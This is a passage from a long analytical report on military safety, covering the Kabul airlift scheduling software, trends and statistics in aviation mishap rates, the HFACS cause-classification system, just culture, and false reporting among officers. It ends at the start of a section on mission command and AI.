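The case also goes against the Berkeley group's idea that experienced people keep a system safe by departing from the rules when necessary. The captain routinely used backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, and this removed safeguards. But the crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, so better organization might have prevented the collision even with the same screens.

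### The Kabul airlift, 2021

Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when aircraft flew out more than 120,000 people. Planners in Qatar used SlapShot, a program built by Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners had previously scheduled refuelling flights by moving magnetic pucks and laminated cards around a whiteboard. Kessel Run's programmers replaced the whiteboard with software that they improved in short cycles with its users. In 2006, Lockheed Martin had won a contract to modernize the same operations centres, but a decade later it still had little contact with users.

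SlapShot had seen only limited use before the airlift (Everstine, 2021, *What can Kabul teach the military about evacuation missions?*), and it failed briefly under the load. Some screens took three to six minutes to appear. Engineers cut this to about three seconds (DVIDS, 2021, *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives*). Ding says the engineers made their repairs within 12 hours, using feedback from the planners. Kessel Run's commander at the time told Ding that this would have been impossible with software delivered in one piece.

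This is good evidence that iterative development lets programmers repair software quickly, but much weaker evidence about safety. *How airmen used a single Google Doc to save thousands of lives* (Roza, 2023) describes how airmen at the airport scheduled landings in a spreadsheet they had put online themselves. The airport had no radar, and crews were getting collision alerts. The alerts stopped after a technician repaired the long-range radio in a Humvee and controllers began marking aircraft positions on a sheet of paper taped to its windshield. Trained people improvised around missing equipment, which is what the Berkeley group means by resilience, although Ding says the group's theory cannot fully account for the result.

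Some of the praise also belongs to a different program. Ding quotes the general in charge calling Kessel Run's software reliable, but the quotation comes from Blumenstein's article *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, which is about a separate application for reporting and emergency management. Even if SlapShot caused no accident in the operation's 2,627 flights, its accident rate could still be as high as one in 876 flights by the rule of three. Ding acknowledges that one mission proves little, and that a planning error would at worst have left an aircraft without fuel support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

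### Leveson's systems approach

The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Ding draws on, criticizes both schools more broadly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that Perrow's chart does not match accident records. It puts aircraft in the most dangerous corner although airliners rarely crash, and puts mining, historically very dangerous, fairly low. The criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow was explaining only system accidents. But he admitted that he might have judged some systems complex because they had many accidents, which would make the chart circular.

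They disagree with the Berkeley group, arguing that carriers are a special case because their technology has changed slowly. The angled deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing system arrived over decades, so crews had time to learn. A carrier's goals also conflict much less in peacetime than in war.

Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while it stays within certain limits, such as the requirement that pilots in a combat zone can tell friend from foe. Operators, software, managers and regulators each enforce some of these limits, and each acts on a model of the system's current state. Even if no part breaks, accidents can happen when a model no longer matches reality or when two controllers act without knowing what the other is doing. Leveson and colleagues therefore map the whole chain of control, in development as well as operation, with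 instructions passing down and reports passing up. Designers have to tell users what they assumed and hear back about what users actually do.

Dhahran fits this account better than it fits the others. The designers assumed short running times, but crews did not know how long was too long. Army officials assumed that no crew ran a battery long enough to cause a problem, and apparently did not check. The computer looked for the missile in the wrong place, and the crew had no reason to doubt it.

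The weakness of this approach is that investigators can find a missing control or report after almost any accident, so testing it requires using it before one happens. Leveson's group did this with a computer model of a NASA space exploration programme, and predicted that rushing development would shorten the schedule by under 2% while making the design much less safe, though this is a forecast, not an observed result. Leveson (2020) also warns that better technology would not be enough for nuclear command, because management contributes at least as much as technology to major losses.

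### How well Ding's theory holds up

Ding chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the older theories. This is a fair test of whether his theory adds anything, and it does. But he also chose them because software played a part, so they cannot show how often waterfall development leads to accidents. To show that, he would also need waterfall systems that worked well and iterative ones that failed. All his cases are American because that is where he had access to interviews and archives. Armed forces that buy software differently may have different problems.

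The Naval Reactors programme has an excellent record, although its slow development to strict requirements is almost the opposite of agile. The office that approves its designs also trains the operators, which suggests that regular contact between designers and users matters more than the speed of development.

Delivering new capabilities faster may even do harm. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that they now arrive faster than older ways of buying and fighting can absorb. When a system's behaviour changes, crews have to relearn it, and its earlier safety record becomes weaker evidence. If a battery completes 1,000 engagements without error but its software changes every 200, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 0.3% from the whole series, but 1.5% from the latest version alone. The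 earlier engagements still provide some evidence if the changes were small, but even a small change to software can have large effects.

Ding accepts that continuous delivery may not suit nuclear command. The same caution should apply to any system that can fire on its own. A faulty update to SlapShot could delay a flight, and engineers could correct it that day, but a faulty update to a Patriot battery in automatic mode might not be discovered until the battery fired at the wrong aircraft.

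## What military aviation mishap rates show

Military aircraft crash often enough, and the services have recorded the crashes for long enough, that researchers can study accident rates instead of inferring reliability from an absence of accidents.

### How the services build a rate

The US military classifies an accident as a Class A mishap, its most serious category, if it kills someone, leaves someone permanently and totally disabled, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2.5 million of damage. Classes B and C cover lesser accidents, and Class C starts at $60,000 of damage or an injury that makes someone miss a day's work. The mishap rate is the number of mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in a fiscal year (October to September). Naval Safety Command (2026) lists 12 Class A aviation mishaps for the Navy in fiscal 2025 and a rate of 1.60, which implies about 750,000 flight hours. Over ten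 years, the Navy's Class A rate for manned aircraft in flight averaged 1.00. At that rate, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours has about a 3% chance of a Class A flight mishap.

Mishap counts depend on the rules for classifying losses. In April 2025 a fighter fell off the carrier USS Harry S. Truman while the ship was turning to avoid a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*, the Navy recorded the incident as a combat loss and left it out of the mishap statistics. But Naval Safety Command (2025) counted a fighter hit by friendly fire four months earlier, because the exemption for enemy action does not cover friendly fire.

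An event also counts once, however many aircraft it destroys. Two Navy jets that collided at an air show in May 2026 make one entry. The August 2026 list also has a single entry for a fighter and a helicopter that AVweb (2026) describes as lost in separate crashes in the South China Sea. The rate doesn't reflect how many people each accident kills, either. *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, a naval blog post by cdrsalamander, lists a ten-year rate of 2.56 for the Marines' V-22 Osprey, slightly better than the Marine average of 2.67. But an Osprey can carry 24 passengers, so a crash can kill far more people than the loss of a fighter.

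The Air Force leaves ground accidents out of its mishap rate, while the Navy includes them in its overall aviation rate. For fiscal 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) gives 39 Class A mishaps across the military. A Scripps News review carried by the television station KATC gives 45 for the same year, including drones and aircraft on the ground.

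The damage threshold for Class A mishaps also changes. It was $1 million in fiscal 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine at the time. Raising it removes some accidents from the category, while more expensive parts move others into it. FLYING gave more expensive components as one reason the number of naval mishaps rose up to fiscal 2021 even though the rate stayed near its ten-year average.

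Mishap totals change after the year ends, as investigators work out what the damage cost. Naval Safety Command (2025) put the Navy's fiscal 2025 total at 14 that November and later cut it to 12.

### The long fall since the 1950s

In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 535 people and destroyed 776 aircraft in accidents, compared with 39 aircraft destroyed in 1996. Their rate of major accidents fell from roughly 50 per 100,000 flight hours in the early 1950s to about 2 by the late 1990s. The definition of a major accident changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but that change could not explain such a large fall.

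The Navy changed the ships, the training and the paperwork at about the same time. The angled deck, which spread through the carrier fleet in the mid-1950s, mattered a great deal. On the old straight deck, a pilot who missed the arresting cables ran into a barrier or the aircraft parked beyond it. On an angled deck he could open the throttle, take off and try again. A mirror landing system gave him a steadier guide to his approach, and later aircraft had more reliable engines.

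The Navy also set up a safety centre to collect and study accident reports. It created replacement squadrons, where pilots learned to fly a particular aircraft before joining the fleet, and in 1959 it standardized maintenance. In 1961 it introduced NATOPS, a programme of standard flying procedures for each type of aircraft, which replaced many local customs. The accident rate more than halved between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, but so many changes overlapped that nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

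### The recent rise

The Class A mishap rate across the military services was 55% higher in the first ten months of fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2020, according to *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (The Independent, 2025), an Associated Press report based on figures the Pentagon gave Senator Elizabeth Warren. In those ten months, accidents killed 25 service members and civilian employees and destroyed 14 aircraft. The Apache helicopter's rate was about 4.5 times its level four years earlier.

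Comparing two single years can easily mislead. According to the same report, the Marine Corps' rate nearly tripled, but the Naval Safety Command's current table lists three Marine Class A aviation mishaps in each of fiscal 2020 and 2024. Marine flying hours did not fall by anything close to two-thirds, so the Pentagon's figures must have used different rules or included accidents that investigators later downgraded.

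The Navy's mishap totals rose in each of the next two years. Everstine (2025), in *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years*, reported 11 Class A flight mishaps in 2025. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported 16 aviation mishaps for fiscal 2026, the most in a decade.

| Fiscal year | Navy Class A aviation mishaps as first reported | After revision | Rate per 100,000 hours |
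|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 9 | 1.15 |
| 2025 | 14 | 12 | 1.60 |
| 2026 | 16 | not yet known | about 2.2 |

The 2026 rate is an estimate that assumes the Navy kept flying at the pace it had set by late August. The ten-year average is 1.31.

The other services did not follow the same pattern. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 54 Class A mishaps across the military in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The Air Force's 2025 total was its lowest in a decade. By late July 2026, the Scripps count had reached 50, compared with 45 in all of 2025, and the Air Force's count had risen by more than the total.

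The Navy has not given a single cause, and it published its 2025 totals without explanation (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that the Truman group's long, intense deployment was partly responsible. John Nance, a former military pilot, suggested to the Associated Press that pilots were still feeling the effects of flying time lost during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both explanations are plausible, but neither man had compared units with different deployments or different amounts of lost flying time.

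### How much of the rise could be chance

Suppose that the Navy flew the same number of hours in 2024 and 2026 and that the underlying accident rate did not change. Each of the 24 mishaps in the two years was then equally likely to fall in either, like the toss of a coin. The chance that 16 or more of them fell in 2026 is

[C(24,16) + C(24,17) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ = 1,271,626 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.076,

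where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k mishaps out of 24. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 16, in that direction, would therefore arise about 8 times in 100. With the revised figure of 9 for 2024, it would be about 11 times in 100. The Navy probably flew slightly fewer hours in 2026, which makes chance a little less likely.

The calculation also overstates the evidence, because people chose 2024 as the comparison year after noticing that it had been a good one. The ten-year average of 1.31 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours is a fairer baseline. At that rate, the Navy would have expected between nine and ten mishaps in 2026. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 4% of years, but the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 30%. The Navy's drop from 15 mishaps in 2022 to seven in 2023 is likewise not enough to conclude that flying became twice as safe in a year.

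Small numbers can also hide a real change. If the Navy's true average rose from 10 mishaps a year to 15, a year at the higher average would still have no more mishaps than a year at the lower one almost one time in five. Part of the recent rise is probably real, since the totals went up twice in a row and the deployments had become harder, but the counts alone are not enough to establish this.

Less serious accidents are more numerous and so give steadier rates, but these rates do not settle the question either, because they can rise while the rate of the most serious accidents falls. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Seeks Aviation Readiness Changes as Accidents Rise*, which summarizes a November 2026 Breaking Defense report, the Army's Class A rate fell in fiscal 2025, but its combined rate for Classes A to C was the highest in at least ten years. Class C mishaps had risen for three years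 running while flying hours fell. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said that the Army had more accidents in the latest year although it flew 150,000 fewer hours than three years before, but he gave no totals.

Crews may be losing their skills, and the Army may have been lucky so far that small accidents did not become large ones. Alternatively, higher repair costs may have pushed more minor damage past $60,000, or units may have become more willing to report it. The Army should give more weight to the rise in Class C mishaps than to the fall in Class A mishaps, because it has only about nine Class A mishaps a year.

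### Classifying the causes

Mishap rates do not explain why aircraft crash, so the services rely largely on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for that. Scott Shappell, a Navy psychologist, and Douglas Wiegmann, of the University of Illinois, developed it for naval aviation in the 1990s. Human error played a part in some 70 to 80% of aviation accidents, but engineers had designed the accident records around mechanical failures, so analysts could not easily tell what kinds of errors people were making.

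Shappell and Wiegmann based HFACS on the work of the British psychologist James Reason, who pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Some of the holes are active failures, the mistakes of the people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, such as poor training or a bad schedule, which may exist for years before they matter. An accident happens when the holes line up. Reason did not specify what the holes were, so HFACS lists categories of them at four levels.

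The collision over Washington in January 2025, in which an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet crashed and 67 people died, is a useful example. AVweb's *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision* describes most of the Army's findings, and an investigator might code them like this:

| Level | What it covers | Washington collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe acts** | errors of skill, judgement or perception, and violations of rules | the helicopter flew above its route's 200-foot ceiling |
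| **Preconditions** | fatigue, poor teamwork, equipment, surroundings | broken radio transmissions, inaccurate altitude readings, the limited view through night-vision goggles |
| **Unsafe supervision** | poor training or planning, known problems left alone | gaps in the pilots' training |
| **Organizational influences** | resources, culture, procedures | the Army did not track near misses adequately or work with the civil aviation authority on known hazards |

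The investigator works backwards from the accident. For each finding, she picks the category that fits best and then asks what made the finding more likely, which usually leads to the level above. Ideally, a second coder does the same independently, and they resolve any disagreements. Analysts then count how many accidents involve each category. One accident can have codes at all four levels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

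The method has had practical uses. Shappell and Wiegmann report that almost a third of the Navy's and Marines' Class A mishaps in the 1990s involved violations, a larger share than in the Army or Air Force. The Navy responded by enforcing its rules more strictly, and the share fell. When they and their colleagues later coded 1,020 American commercial aviation accidents, most of the causes concerned the crew or the environment, and far fewer concerned supervisors or the organization. But the coders worked from finished accident reports, so organizational causes would seldom appear in the results if the original investigators had seldom asked about them.

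### Whether coders agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when one answer is very common. Two coders who each attribute 82% of accidents to human factors, choosing the accidents at random, will agree in about 70% of cases (0.82² + 0.18²). If coders with the same 82% rate agree in 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.5, which is only moderate.

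Wiegmann and Shappell reported good agreement between raters, with a kappa of about 0.7, in an early study of airline accidents. In 2015 they and Tracy Cohen reviewed more than a hundred publications on HFACS and found only 14 with usable tests of reliability, most of which reported acceptable agreement. However, two of the three reviewers had invented the system, and independent results are less favourable. In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested the Australian Defence Force's version in a military air traffic control unit and found low agreement on both detailed and broad categories, even when the same people recoded the same reports months later. Also in 2010, Paul O'Connor and colleagues found that trained raters often disagreed when they used the US Defense Department's version, which divides the categories into well over a hundred finer codes.

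These results suggest that the broad levels are usable if coders are careful, and that small differences between the finer categories mean little. Even a high kappa would not show that the codes are correct, since two coders who both overlook the same cause would still agree.

### Where the investigator stops

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out that an accident has no natural first cause. Investigators trace events backwards and stop when they reach an explanation that seems familiar or something they know how to fix. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, goes further. He thinks that "human error" is a label investigators attach afterwards, and that sorting errors into finer categories only relabels them.

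Obadal said that human factors account for 82% of the Army's Class A accidents and that crews were not flying enough to stay proficient. In a typical case, a pilot mishandles a landing because he has flown too few hours that month. He may have flown too little because his unit's helicopters were waiting for repairs. Obadal said that fewer than 60% of Army aircraft were fully ready for their missions, against a goal of 75%. Congress's auditors blame shortages of parts and trained mechanics for the poor readiness of at least one Army helicopter, the Chinook. An investigator could reasonably record this accident as pilot error, poor supervision or a failure of supply, and all three may be true, but each calls for a different remedy.

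It is also unclear how many mishaps the 82% is based on. The figure cannot come from 2025 alone if the Army had nine Class A mishaps that year, as Scripps counted, because seven out of nine is 78% and eight out of nine is 89%. Nine out of 11 would give 82%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 98%. If the figure covers many years, it is more precise but less informative about the recent rise.

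The Washington collision is one example of this problem. According to Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*, the Army identified two broken radio transmissions as the key factor, which kept details about the jet from the helicopter's crew. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, agreed that the radio contributed, but named the civil aviation authority's airspace design and safety management as primary causes. The helicopter route could leave as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing jet. The original HFACS has no level for hazards created by another organization, though later versions for railways and mining add one.

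### What this means for the three theories

The long decline in naval aviation accidents is strong evidence against the view that technology determines the accident rate and organizations can do little about it. Perrow does not quite hold that view, and some of the decline came from the looser coupling he recommends, since the angled deck gave pilots a second chance to land. NATOPS and the replacement squadrons, which improved training and spread what the Navy had learned, fit the Berkeley group's theory. Because the Navy made these changes together, the accident rate is not enough to determine which theory explains more of the decline.

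Recent figures are hard to use for a different reason. Class A rates count Perrow's system accidents together with all other deadly or expensive accidents. Of the nine flight mishaps on the Navy's August 2026 list, three were engine fires in which the aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. The list describes each accident in one line, which is too little to tell whether any of them was a system accident. Even if the overall rate fell by 90%, the number of system accidents might not change.

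Ding's theory has the opposite problem. Coders can record a confusing display as a precondition, but HFACS has no obvious place for the meeting where officials and a contractor decided what the display would show. A database coded with HFACS will therefore show few accidents that began in procurement, even if many did.

The rates are most relevant to the Berkeley group's claim that reliability depends on constant training. If the claim is right, accidents should increase when crews fly less. The Army's Class C figures fit this prediction. Its Class A rate for 2025 does not, but there were so few Class A mishaps that this is only weak evidence against the claim. A better test would compare squadrons that fly the same aircraft on similar missions but get different amounts of flying time. The Aviation Mishap Task Force, which the Pentagon set up in 2026 to study the underlying causes of mishaps,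 should be able to get the records for this comparison.

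## Whether the armed forces hear about their own errors

A destroyed helicopter enters the mishap statistics whether or not its unit wants to report it, but a wrong setting corrected in time enters the record only if someone chooses to report it. The Berkeley group's theory depends on such reports, because an organization cannot learn from small failures if the people who see them don't report them.

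Military careers give people reasons to keep quiet about errors. A US officer whom promotion boards pass over twice usually has to leave the service, and cannot move to a competing employer at the same rank. When a board has more good candidates than places, one bad entry in an officer's file can rule them out, and the superior who hears about an error often also writes the officer's evaluation. Sagan thought blame had kept the nuclear commands from learning, whereas the Berkeley researchers saw officers congratulate deck hands who had rightly stopped operations. The two schools differ partly over whether blame or praise is the typical response.

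### Just culture

Reason argues in *Achieving a safe culture* that a safe organization has to be an informed one, which depends on its people reporting, and that they will report only in a "just culture". GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation industry guide, gives his earlier definition of the term: an atmosphere of trust in which the organization encourages and even rewards people for providing safety information, but makes clear the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

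That definition leaves open where to put the line. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a guide for hospital executives, distinguishes four kinds of conduct, which can overlap:

- **Human error:** someone inadvertently does other than they should have done.
- **Negligence:** someone fails to notice a risk that they should have noticed.
- **Recklessness:** someone sees a substantial, unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway.
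- **Knowing violation:** someone deliberately breaks a rule, whether or not they see any danger in it.

Marx then compares ways of deciding whom to punish. One Texas hospital based punishment largely on the outcome of an error. A nurse got 5 points for a medication error that did no harm and 70 for one that killed the patient, and she could be fired for more than 55. A careful nurse could therefore be fired for a fatal error, while a drunk nurse whose error did no harm could keep her job.

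Other organizations punish any deliberate breach of a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes roughly this approach, sparing pilots who report a violation only if it was inadvertent. But one US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, and most of these violations were shop-floor habits that nobody recognized as dangerous. If the airline punished every knowing violation, its mechanics would say they had followed the procedure, and it would never learn about the habits.

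Marx favours judging people by the risk they knew they were taking, and many organizations that want people to report errors now punish only recklessness. He also presents the argument that the threat of punishment for negligence gives people another reason to take care. He replies that accidents fell steeply in aviation and industry after employers made it safe to report mistakes, though he offers no controlled comparison.

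Sidney Dekker distrusts the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior because someone has to draw it. In *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024), he writes that managers in a retributive just culture ask which rule someone broke and what the person deserves. He associates this approach with hidden incidents, and adds that the more power people have in an organization, the fairer they think its system is. He would rather ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to provide it. His objection is especially strong in armed forces, where a commander may investigate an error, judge it, and be partly responsible for it. Still, a squadron has to decide whether a pilot should fly tomorrow, and discussing everyone's needs will not always settle that.

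### One error under two rules

Suppose a mechanic finishes work on a jet engine at two in the morning and signs a form to confirm that all his tools are back in their box. At breakfast he realizes that a torch is missing. The jet is due to take off at ten, and if the torch is still in the engine, it could destroy the engine in flight. If he reports it, the squadron will ground the jet and search it.

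| What happened at two o'clock | Just culture, judged by risk | Zero-defect rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone interrupted his count, and he thought he had finished it | no punishment; an interrupted count now starts again from the beginning | reprimand |
| He skipped the count, as everyone on the night shift does | coaching; supervisors find out why the shift skips it | reprimand |
| He knew the torch was missing and signed anyway | discipline | reprimand |

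Under a zero-defect rule, any error counts against the person who made it. A mechanic who thinks he left a torch in a jet is then tempted to go out early and look for it on his own. If he finds it, the squadron never learns that its night shift doesn't count tools.

Suppose a service member who has made an error cares only about his career. Let R be the penalty if he reports the error, H the penalty if he hides it and it later comes out, and q the chance that it does come out. He will report when R is less than q × H. If hiding an error doubles the penalty, he will report only if the chance of discovery is above one half. If only 2% of hidden errors come to light, H would have to be more than 50 times R for him to report. If reporting carries no penalty, he will report however small the chance of discovery.

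Most mechanics would report the torch anyway, because a pilot could die. But conscience is a weaker motive when the error looks trivial, and high-reliability organizations are supposed to collect reports of trivial errors too.

### Privileged testimony and anonymous reports

The US services deal with part of this problem by investigating serious accidents twice. One investigation, by a safety board, looks only for causes, to prevent a repetition. The board can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, and the services keep those statements and the board's deliberations confidential under what lawyers call the safety privilege. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case that began with a pilot's ejection, that the Freedom of Information Act did not oblige the Air Force to release such statements.

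A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. Its investigators can use the wreckage and flight data, but they have to interview the witnesses again, and a witness can refuse to incriminate himself. Outsiders usually see only the legal report, so they cannot check whether the service acted on what its crews said in confidence. The arrangement also doesn't protect a career completely, since a commander can still remove someone on other evidence.

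The privilege mainly helps after an accident. For errors that do no damage, the services have borrowed from civil aviation, where NASA has collected pilots' reports since 1976 and removes their names before the FAA sees them. The Navy has long circulated anonymous reports under the name "Anymouse", and the Air Force has a similar reporting programme for aircrew and another that analyses flight recorder data. In Grosz's *Success of Proactive Safety Programs Relies on "Just Culture" Acceptance*, an official of the command that flies the Air Force's transports and tankers bases its programmes on Reason's definition.

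Little information is public about how much crews use these programmes, and a count of reports would be ambiguous anyway, since a rise could mean more errors or more candour. Comparing the reports with flight recorder data could resolve the ambiguity. If the recorders showed 200 unsafe approaches in a year and crews had reported 20 of them, the reporting rate would be 10%. Marx cites a Harvard professor's estimate that hospital reporting systems pick up only 2 to 3% of major errors. The Army has particular reason to do the calculation because, by its own account, it had not adequately tracked near misses before the Washington collision.

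### *Lying to Ourselves*

The best-known evidence that officers hide bad news comes from the Army's own War College. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) begins with the amount of compulsory training. A 2002 War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of it into 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the required training and paperwork before deploying.

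If officers can't do everything required of them and aren't allowed to admit it, some of their reports must be false. Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers to find out how they coped: captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most at first denied ever making a false report. After about 20 minutes they started to talk about "fudging" and "checking the box", and then gave examples.

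In one squad, the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member. A captain reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, knowing they would break down if anyone moved them. Staff officers in the Pentagon said they did not believe the figures they received.

Some of the false reports came from war zones. Units had to prepare a slide presentation after every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said that some units avoided the work by not reporting contacts. Another officer changed a distance in a brain-injury report to keep a lieutenant from being evacuated during a handover between units.

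Wong and Gerras think that officers stop seeing false reporting as a moral matter, partly because they sign so many reports, and that they tell themselves the lies protect their soldiers. Careers also matter. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reports 85% completion will stand out if everyone else has reported 100%. Another compared his peers to vultures waiting for someone to tell the truth.

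The study does not show how common lying is among officers, because Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count how many officers admitted what, and they chose which quotations to include. Many of the lies concerned paperwork that officers thought pointless. One officer insisted that reports of casualties and firefights were prompt and accurate because everyone knew why headquarters needed them. This suggests that an armed force can get honest safety reports if crews see somebody act on them.

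The disagreement about accidental weapon discharges is more worrying. Some officers thought a discharge could go unreported if it was a simple mistake, while others considered it a serious breach that leaders had to report. An accidental shot that hits nobody is a near miss. If officers decide for themselves which ones matter, headquarters cannot tell whether a unit that reports few discharges has had few or has left some unreported.

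### What the aviation commission heard

Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety after a run of fatal accidents. From 2013 to 2018, accidents killed 198 people, destroyed 157 aircraft and caused $9.41 billion in losses, according to Marine Corps Times' *Pilots, maintainers are worn out and under trained, aviation safety commission says* (2020). The commission blamed too few flying hours, parts shortages, a high pace of operations and administrative distractions. It visited more than 200 military and civilian organizations, according to King (2021), in *The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety 2020 Report*. Its chairman, Cody (2020), said in *Chairman Cody Opening Statement to HASC Readiness Subcommittee* that it had unlimited access to units and safety data.

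King, who ran flight safety for the Air Force's transport command, found the views from the flight line "surprisingly candid", and wrote that many aviators and mechanics shared the concerns. Crews may have spoken more freely to visitors who had no influence over their careers. But senior officers did not need a commission to learn that pilots were flying too little, since the services track flying hours closely. The problem looks more like a failure to act on bad news than a failure to hear it, and a reporting programme cannot fix that.

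The commission therefore proposed a joint safety council reporting to the deputy defense secretary, and Congress later created one. Another 26 service members died in mishaps while the commission was working, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Air Safety Panel Recommends Flight Hour Increase, Emphasis on Maintenance, Steady Funding*.

### The case for firing commanders

Many naval officers would say that strict accountability prevents accidents. A captain answers for everything that happens on his ship, even while he is asleep. Headquarters cannot watch a ship at sea, but the captain decides how the crew trains and who stands watch, and he influences whether a nervous junior officer dares to wake him. If a collision would end his command, he has a strong reason to get those things right.

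The services do remove commanders. The Navy removed the captain of USS San Francisco after the submarine hit the undersea mountain in 2005. After the John S. McCain collision in 2017, it removed the ship's two senior officers and the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, whose ships had had four serious accidents that year. In 2007 the Air Force removed several commanders after a bomber carried six nuclear warheads across the United States without anyone realizing they were aboard. The next year, after the service also mishandled nuclear weapons parts, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out its top civilian and top general.

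These last cases support the argument best. Accident investigators tend to find fault with crews, and relief of command is one of the few penalties that reach the people who set schedules and budgets. However, most reliefs depend on the outcome, like the points at the Texas hospital, so a captain who sails with an exhausted crew and has no accident usually keeps his command.

Strict accountability for scores can lead people to falsify them, as it did among the missile crews. In 2014 the Air Force found that nearly half the launch officers at one base had cheated on a proficiency exam or known about the cheating, and it fired nine officers. The pass mark was 90%, but crews believed they needed 100% to be promoted. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, blamed the cheating on this demand for perfection.

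Relieving commanders can encourage reporting if they are removed for hiding problems, or discourage it if they are removed for disclosing them. Lists of relieved commanders don't show which the services do more often. Finding out would require following the careers of captains who said their ships were not ready to sail.

### The 2025 changes

In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told several hundred generals and admirals that he was ending the "zero-defect command culture", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*. He signed eleven memoranda, several of which affect the consequences of making, admitting or reporting an error.

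Some of Hegseth's changes reduce the harm a mistake does to an officer's career. He gave officials 45 days to rewrite the rules on adverse information, the damaging material that promotion boards see in an officer's file. An allegation now has to be more likely true than not, boards should generally disregard material over ten years old, and the same event should not count against someone at one promotion after another. An open investigation should not normally block a promotion or a school place. Task & Purpose quotes a former Army lawyer, Robert Capovilla, whose clients missed such chances for months during investigations and could not get the time back after being cleared. James Reason and David Marx would probably approve of these changes.

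Hegseth also cut compulsory training, much as Wong and Gerras had recommended, in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). But on the same day he added a second annual fitness test for active-duty troops, a requirement to check gas-mask fit yearly and report completion rates, and penalties for leaders who do not enforce body-fat standards. These rules may lead to more false entries, since Wong and Gerras mention a promotion board that found raters exaggerating sergeants' heights to keep them within the weight limits.

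Other changes make complaining riskier. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct, now have seven working days to open a case or close the complaint. They must normally close complaints about events more than a year old, and they must keep records of people who complain repeatedly without credible evidence. Hegseth also told officials to make clear that a knowingly false discrimination complaint may be a crime. He said in his speech that there would be "no more anonymous complaints", according to the Department of War, but his written order was narrower. It replaced anonymous discrimination complaints with confidential ones and asked for a change to the rules of evidence that could protect what complainants say, somewhat as the safety privilege protects witnesses.

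Hegseth said that people had "weaponized" the inspector general system. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* says he offered no evidence for this and calls the Pentagon's inspector general independent and credible. ABC News (2025) notes that there are limits to how much the handling of offences such as sexual harassment can change without Congress, which wrote the military's criminal code.

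None of the memoranda changes the safety privilege or the aviation reporting programmes, so a pilot who reports her own mistake should be at least as well protected as before. Someone who reports a superior's misconduct may be less protected, and such reports can matter for safety. The cheating at the Navy's reactor school came to light because a sailor who had been offered the answers told his superiors. A stricter threshold for complaints might not have stopped him, but it would give a sailor with a suspicion and no proof more reason to hesitate.

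The figures Hegseth asked the services to track include how fast investigators close cases, how many they close at intake, and how many complaints prove justified. These figures will not show whether people are hesitating to complain. If honest complainants gave up along with the frivolous ones, the backlog would shrink and the system would appear to be working well.

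## Who decides: mission command and centralization through AI

An organization that hears about a problem also needs someone with the knowledge and authority to act on it. During high-tempo operations on the carriers that the Berkeley group studied, authority passed to the people who knew most about the task, whatever their rank. AI may change who those people are. If software brings every sensor's data to a headquarters, senior officers may conclude that they know most and keep the decisions for themselves. If the same software runs on a company commander's tablet, the commander may have less need to consult headquarters.

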